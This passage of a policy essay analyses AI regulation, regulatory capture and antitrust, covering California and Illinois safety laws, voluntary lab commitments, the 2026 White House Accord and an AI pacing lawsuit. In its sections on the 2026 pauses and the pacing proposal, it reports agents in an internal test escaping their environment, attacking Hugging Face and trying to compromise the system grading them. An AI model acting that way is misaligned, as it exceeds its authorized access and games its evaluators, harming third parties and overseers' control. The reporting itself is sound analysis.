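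OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic also opposed it at first, but later wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this". AI Now, which considered the bill a narrow, baseline measure, treats the episode as proof that the industry's earlier enthusiasm for regulation was shallow. It notes that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. In May 2025 he testified to the Senate again and urged it not to make "a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his 2023 appearance.

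This record counts against one form of the entrenchment objection. If expensive safety rules protected the leading labs from competition, those labs should have defended SB 1047. Most of the industry fought it, although Elon Musk, who owned a lab that the bill might well have covered, supported it. The record fits capture better, since the labs' later conduct matches fairly well Blumenthal's description of companies that are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". It also complicates AI Now's view that safety work ties government to industry, since safety advocates and the labs were mostly on opposite sides of this fight.

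### The $500 million line

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Newsom signed it, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and provides for cloud computing for smaller developers and researchers. StateScoop reported that groups such as Tech Oversight California and the Center for Digital Democracy had urged Newsom to sign, arguing that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged.

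The bill lost some force before it became law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Raising the threshold helps mid-sized labs compete, but dropping the audits helps only the companies still covered, since small firms were already exempt. That is consistent with capture, although the senator also had reason to ask for less because his last bill was vetoed.

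Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out its terms. The heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. From 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law, which includes following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours.

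The various proposals compare as follows:

| | Main duties cover | Outside checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's license (2023) | Models above a computing or capability line | Agency that can revoke the license, plus audits | No law |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or similar capability | Audits from 2028 in committee amendments | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Audits dropped | Signed |
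| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Annual audits from 2028 | Signed |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, so similar laws in all three come close to a national standard. The large labs wanted a uniform rule because different rules in each state would cost them more. That is a self-interested reason to support the law, but the law doesn't disadvantage startups, because its main duties fall only on the large labs.

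The left has more reason to worry about how little the law demands. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the law, told Dougherty that it tests only whether a company follows its own safety plan. If a company promises to do four things and does them, the auditor confirms that it did, even if the model is still too dangerous to release. The agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have refused to license such a model, so the laws that OpenAI supported in 2026 are weaker than its chief executive's earlier proposal.

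The penalties are also small. Levi and colleagues give a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit did cost $10 million, a lab that cared only about money would skip it and pay the fine, unless the attorney general could count several violations at once. The publicity would probably hurt the lab more than the fine. If the figures in the two-lab table are in millions of dollars, a $3 million fine is far below the $200 million that would make slowing the better choice, and SB 315 does not require any lab to slow down.

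Thresholds also trade some safety for openness. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The computing threshold will therefore cover many models that are no longer at the frontier, and the revenue threshold will have to protect small developers from the heavier duties. Better algorithms also let a developer match an older frontier model with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below both thresholds. Altman conceded in 2023 that a smaller model can still do great harm. A capability threshold would cover such a model, but someone would have to test small developers' models to find out which ones qualify, and the compliance costs would return.

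### Who audits the labs

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits because private auditors would make subjective judgments without national standards. Critics of capture should take this point seriously, because without an outside standard an auditor may have little to go on except the company's own plan. Under SB 315, the company also chooses the auditor.

Two California laws of September 2026 address part of this. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework that requires assessors to have the right expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. Working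 groups will gather input from interested parties to identify safety standards. This gives the labs another way to influence the standards, because they will know more about the subject than almost any other participant.

In 2025, AI Now attacked an early version of SB 813 as a way for companies to certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as protection against lawsuits. McNerney's office lists no such protection among the law's main features. Such protection could make a voluntary assessment worse for the public than no assessment, because it would weaken lawsuits, the check that depends least on a regulator and the one Hawley preferred for that reason. If the law doesn't include it, the main risk is that the labs that most need checking will never volunteer.

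### Whether there is competition to protect

All of this assumes that a badly designed rule could close an open market, but some antimonopoly scholars think the AI market is closing anyway. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two.

An example shows why this might fit AI. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $1 a year. One firm with 100 million customers spends $1.1 billion. Two firms that split those customers spend $2.1 billion together, because each pays for training. If they compete on price, they push it down toward $1 and neither recovers the cost of training. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a firm with more users collects more data, builds a better model and attracts still more users. They want the government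 to act now, for example by regulating AI companies' prices and products or by financing a public competitor.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap, so the leader's costs are a poor guide to what a competitor must spend. They also argue that user data matters less than it did, because labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems in virtual environments. Engineers can build those environments without millions of users.

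Suppose a follower in the example can train an equally good model six months later for $50 million. The two firms then spend $1,150 million in total. One firm would still be slightly cheaper, so the industry still meets the textbook definition. But a newcomer now needs $50 million instead of $1,000 million, and the cost of entry matters more for entrenchment than the definition does. David Bellamy's estimate that his open-source institute trails the leaders by about six months is consistent with their account.

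Both authors object to antimonopoly rules, but they do not oppose AI regulation in general. They have ties to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. They say that a modest amount of market power may help by rewarding innovation, and that the best response to it, for now, may be to do nothing.

The entrenchment objection is strongest if Goldstein and Salib are right that cheap followers keep the market open, because a license requirement that covered those followers would do real damage to competition. A licensing law would then need to exempt most followers and accept that some of them will have models as capable as last year's licensed ones. If one or two firms will dominate whatever the government does, licensing would do little further harm to competition, and regulating the winners like a railroad becomes more attractive.

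Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, the markets where the antimonopoly case is strongest. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold two-thirds of the global cloud market, and Nvidia holds 90 percent of the market for graphics processors. The institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that this oligopoly "hurts innovation far more than regulation does". A follower that can train a model cheaply may still have to rent its computers from a company that sells a rival model.

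Open Markets therefore wants regulators to treat cloud computing as a public utility, open to all customers on fair terms, and the government to build its own computing capacity. A license for model developers would do neither, but a legislature could combine licensing with both. SB 53 put safety duties for the largest labs and a public computing program, CalCompute, in the same law.

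## Promises the labs made to governments, 2023 to 2026

While legislators argued over licenses and thresholds, the labs promised governments that they would take precautions voluntarily. These promises carry no fines, so in the two-lab table they can work only through reputation, which does little unless outsiders can check whether the labs comply. A lab that promises to slow and then races gains 200, so it will keep its word only if it expects to lose more than 200 in trust, customers or staff by breaking it. If outsiders would notice only one breach in four, the loss on discovery has to exceed 800, which is as much as the lab earns when both slow.

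### The eight commitments of 2023

In July 2023, two months after Altman's Senate testimony, the White House obtained commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

The companies promised to have inside and outside testers check their models for dangerous capabilities, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. None of the eight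 limited how fast a company could develop AI. The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well the companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words, and searched for public evidence on all 16 companies up to the end of 2024. A company earned one point for an indicator only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

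The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety association, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. The results on single indicators are more revealing:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
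|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Very few could show that they had shared private information with the government or given a safety team real authority. A critic of the profit motive would expect this, and Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the perfect score for describing capabilities to market forces.

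But cost doesn't explain all of the gaps. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though a lab has strong commercial reasons to keep thieves away from its most valuable property. Some of them hardly develop models at all, and others may have kept quiet about their defenses for security reasons. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent. Only the lower one fits its other figures, because five companies with at most two points out of three can't lift the average of sixteen above 21 percent.)

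A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. The companies never agreed to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some of the scoring was generous. Companies that make no sound or image models automatically got the point for labeling, and Meta got the point for protecting children because of a partnership with the child safety group Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores also cannot show whether a company would have done the same things without promising anything. They do show that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and a promise that works through reputation depends on what outsiders can confirm.

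Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. They recommend that future promises be precise, fit each company's business, and come with public proof, such as a report six months after signing.

### Pledges to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. The commitments went further than the previous round of promises because each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no government gained any power to enforce them.

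Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do, with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models advanced faster than its protections. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it would halt further development of any model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted pledges like these in a letter.

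OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly first. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

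The old pledge could have left Anthropic slowing alone, the worst position in the two-lab table. Under the new policy, it slows only when it is well ahead, when slowing would hurt it least. If every lab adopted this rule, there might never be a pause, because neither the labs behind the leader nor a leader with a narrow lead would have to stop.

Left critics apply the profit objection to this episode, arguing that a company keeps a promise until doing so threatens its revenue or market position, and then changes the promise. Anthropic's revision fits this account well, but it fits the safety advocates' account equally well, because a lab that cared only about safety might also refuse to let a less careful rival take the lead. Both accounts predict that a pledge made by one lab alone will not hold under competition, so this case cannot show which is right.

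Anthropic's replacement of its pledge exposes a weakness that Wang and colleagues' recommendations would not fix. Anthropic made the change publicly, which probably costs a company less trust than secretly breaking a pledge would. Better monitoring can catch a company that violates its policy, but it can't stop the company from writing a weaker one.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against the left's reading came a few months later. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that during an internal test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents. OpenAI described its first pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported a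 wider halt in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), and Reuters covered a cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Lab and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
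| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also said that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. So the labs do sometimes stop even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave up an October release, though no law required it to, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused part of its training six months after it dropped its pledge, which suggests that a lab's written promises are a poor guide to when it will stop.

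Self-interest can still explain much of this. A lab whose models break into other companies' computers faces lawsuits and investigations. By 30 September the Federal Trade Commission had disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which had been under way for weeks according to the newsletter AI Central. The self-interest explanation fits Fudenberg and Koh's result, because the July attack sharply raised the danger to the firms. A harder test would be a model that earned its developer a lot of money and endangered only other people.

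GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, comes closest to such a test. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began the release, at first to a limited group of organizations, and with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI paused, added safeguards and went on, roughly as the 2025 framework promised. But OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were adequate, and it had a product waiting to go on sale. The left's reading is right that the company with money at stake in a pause also decides when the pause ends, though it is wrong if it means that labs never make sacrifices for safety.

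### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a new promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered officials the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the Accord concerns today's models rather than hypothetical systems that outperform humans at nearly everything. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All of their companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also signed in 2023, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended without signing.

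The Accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which sets out four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
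2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that this may raise antitrust problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes another line, on possible legislation: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps."

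No court can enforce the Accord. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading progressive Democrat, responded the same day, "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster." Representative Yvette Clarke complained of "more promises made and broken in secret". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

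Warren's post contains no argument, but one can be made from the record. OpenAI had the best score in Wang and colleagues' study, and its models carried out the July attack. A company can therefore keep most of its promises and still lose control of its models, either because the promises don't cover what goes wrong or because formally keeping them is not enough.

The Accord's first layer covers what went wrong in July, as it deals with models that break into other systems during training. In other respects the Accord is weaker than the earlier promises. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, and the Accord has no such clause. In 2023 the companies promised to publish reports on their models' limits and risks. Under the Accord the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish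 anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor and sets the standard the auditor applies, as under the Illinois law, but Illinois can fine a company that fails to comply.

AI Central argues that the Accord could entrench its six signatories. If Congress turns the Accord's four layers into law, the signatories will already comply, while smaller developers will have to start from scratch. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, already includes many of the Accord's principles. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would spare small developers most of the cost.

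AI Central also says the Accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both called for binding federal rules that September, but not of Meta, because Zuckerberg had distanced himself from calls for a slowdown. Amodei told reporters at the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to WHDH's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

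### What has happened since October

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he chose Clayton to lead it. Three other officials run it with Clayton, including Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to AI Central, Ferguson has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027.

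The signatories had made little visible progress until 3 December, when they met the task force and accepted some deadlines. According to the White House account quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

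This partly answers the complaint that the Accord had no deadlines. It also gives the Accord one advantage over the law, since Illinois does not require its first audits until 2028. A missed date still carries no penalty, and the White House has not said that the public will see the auditors' findings. In November, Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so it would gain from strict standards for auditors. The question is still a good one, because an auditor whom a lab can replace next year has a reason to be lenient.

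### Where safety advocates and the left disagree

Safety advocates had made much the same criticism before the Accord existed. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government examines the most capable models before their release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, called it a step in the right direction. But in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) he added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that "just trust the companies" had never been a viable policy. He wanted a mandatory review before release, with a government power to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

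Warren would probably agree with most of that. The disagreement begins with what the government should examine. In May 2026 the research institute Data & Society responded to the first reports of the plan with *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*. The institute called government oversight long overdue but objected to "a single point of intervention", a laboratory test of a few models labeled "frontier". It wanted checks all the way from development to use, including audits, assessments of AI's wider effects and privacy protections. It pointed out that the federal center responsible for the tests had called monitoring after release crucial.

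Aguirre would answer that the most dangerous abilities appear first in the newest models. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws that experts had missed for decades. A government that waits to see how people use such a model may learn about the flaws from an attack. Data & Society's argument is stronger for harms that depend on use. A model that passes every laboratory test can still do harm when an employer uses it to reject job applicants or a landlord uses it to choose tenants, and a test for national security risks would never find that harm.

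A government could pursue both aims. Neither would have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test inside the company, before a pre-release review or post-release monitoring would have begun. The Accord covers more than either proposal on this point because it includes controls during training, but those controls are only promised.

The second disagreement is about who takes part. Data & Society objected that the planned working group reportedly included only government and industry, and it wanted seats for independent researchers, labor representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI affects. In his statement, Aguirre called for a stronger government role and didn't mention any of these groups. The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure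 providers and AI companies. That is a broader group than the one Data & Society criticized, but Trump did not list unions or state regulators, and all four leaders are federal officials.

Some critics on the left would reject the arrangement even with those seats. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, a group that campaigns against data centers, told Common Dreams that trusting a profit-driven industry to regulate itself was like expecting an arsonist to make a good firefighter. He wants political leaders to refuse superintelligence and halt construction of the largest data centers. Aguirre's review would let a company build and sell any model that passed, but Jones objects to the building as well. Aguirre's proposal would apply equally to a nonprofit or a state laboratory, whereas Jones traces the danger to the pursuit of profit. Profit-driven firms did sometimes pause in 2026, which weakens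 Jones's comparison. But the firms set the terms of every pause, so the pauses don't weaken the case for a binding limit, which Jones and Aguirre both support.

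## The 2026 pacing proposal and the cartel charge

The White House Accord leaves each lab free to choose its own speed. About two weeks before it, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further and called on the leading labs to slow down together. The heads of three rivals publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, some customers of the four companies had sued them all, alleging an illegal agreement.

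### From the June essay to the September lawsuit

The Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company, had floated the idea in a June essay on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. In a passage Felstead quotes, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The conditions were demanding because several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

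The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, turned to governments instead. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Also in July, during a planned test inside OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents also tried to compromise the system grading them. The economic damage was small, but OpenAI had lost control of its own models.

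By early September some senior people at the labs were openly hoping for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards.

Amodei's essay followed within days. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for acting. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed how a swarm of agents could turn on targets that nobody had told it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about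 the danger. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
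3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought regulation would work best, because it also covers labs that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He knew this raised an antitrust problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the government mediate the talks, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

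Elon Musk shared the essay about an hour later with the comment "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. But Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Press accounts of these replies mention no agreed speed, starting date or penalty for cheating.

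On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, renamed after SpaceX acquired it) in federal court in San Francisco, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawyers in the case, Buist v. Anthropic, built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as the acceptance, and they cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier. The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get less for their money because the models would have improved faster under competition.

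The plaintiffs accept that any lab may slow down on its own, and that the labs may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-making companies control its safety. This seems at odds with the complaint, which asks for compensation because AI may improve too slowly, but someone could hold both views if they thought the labs' agreement would serve the labs and neither their customers nor the public.

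### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se and refuse to hear any justification for them. The Supreme Court has explained that such agreements are so likely to harm competition that studying each one is not worth the trouble.

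A slowdown pact could fall into this forbidden group, because the labs would be agreeing to develop or release less than they otherwise would. Even Musk's version, in which companies continue research but keep new capabilities off the market, would be an output limit if rivals agreed on it. According to Legal 500's commentary *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* ("Sued for wanting to go slower", 2026), the American law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile defense for such a pact.

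If a court did agree to weigh the pact, the labs would want to argue that unrestrained competition makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court heard much the same argument in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which defended its ethics rule against competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger public health and safety. The argument had some merit, since an engineer who wins a contract by undercutting everyone may have to spend less on inspections. But the Court called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, and a trade association could not ask judges to reverse that decision for its own industry.

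Felstead thinks a court might treat the labs more leniently than the engineers, because an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. This distinction is weak, because the people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either. The design of the restraint is a better ground for treating the labs differently. The engineers permanently banned competitive bidding on every project. A pause that starts when a model fails a safety test and ends when its developer has fixed the problem restrains much less. Amodei's rivals endorsed something closer to a general agreement to go slower, which has no such limits.

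The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the venture has notified the government. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for pacing agreements. Congress wrote the act for companies that want to do research together, whereas companies in a pacing agreement would be agreeing to do less research.

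A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a planned arrangement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that such guidance commits only the agency itself. Judges may find it persuasive, but subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue.

### Who profits from a slower race

In the two-lab table, slowing together raises each lab's profit from 400 to 800 because each spends less on racing. Each lab gains the extra 400 whether the slowdown removes half the danger or none of it.

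The American Conservative makes this argument about the real companies. It argues that racing makes them lose money, and that pacing would let them cut spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor will overtake them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), also from the right, estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025 and that OpenAI will lose about $14 billion this year. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a suspicious reader can take it as an admission that pacing serves the companies' commercial interests.

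The result depends on customers continuing to pay. Slowing would earn each lab no more than racing if the market in the table shrank from 2,000 to 1,200, a fall of 40 percent. This could happen if customers left for developers outside the pact, such as Chinese companies with cheap open models. Members of a pact therefore have a reason to want restrictions on outsiders, and The American Conservative asks whether open models are the real target of the regulation that Amodei favors. Members who care about safety have the same incentive, because an outsider who keeps racing also defeats the purpose of slowing down.

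Antitrust law reduces the temptation because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If slower progress costs the labs' customers *U*, and the customers sue and win, the two labs owe 3*U*, or 1.5*U* each. The pact then leaves each lab with 800 − 1.5*U*, which is more than the 400 it earns by racing only if *U* is below about 267.

The law therefore deters agreements that cost customers a lot, but the damages don't depend on *H*, the harm that a slowdown spares everyone outside the labs. A pact that costs customers 300 leaves each lab with 350, so the labs race, even if the pact would have prevented a disaster that did 10,000 in harm. A pact that costs customers 100 and prevents nothing leaves each lab with 650 and is still worth signing. A court that followed the engineers' case would deliberately exclude *H*, because weighing public safety against competition is Congress's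 job. This gives the left's preference for statutes over private pacts a sound legal basis, whatever the labs' motives.

A motive is also weak evidence that the labs have formed a cartel. The plaintiffs need to prove an agreement, and the public record contains little evidence of one beyond an essay and some approving posts. OpenAI's first pauses came in August, before the essay, and the Hugging Face incident was an obvious cause. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* pointed out that in November Anthropic was still developing more advanced models.

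What the labs told each other in private about their plans for future models would matter far more to the plaintiffs' case than anything posted on 12 September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a broader slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The three were also working on an industry standards body, and Altman reportedly told his staff that it could not depend on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

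### The antimonopoly left's case

Former antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration replied that Amodei did not need permission. Lina Khan wrote two days after the essay that existing law covered "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and had no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. He added that real cooperation on safety needs no exemption, because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Alvaro Bedoya agreed.

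Hanley and Rao accept safety talks among the labs as a stopgap until there is "real leadership" in Washington, but they regard the call for an exemption as a ruse. They object to the labs asking for legal immunity while the government has no rules of its own.

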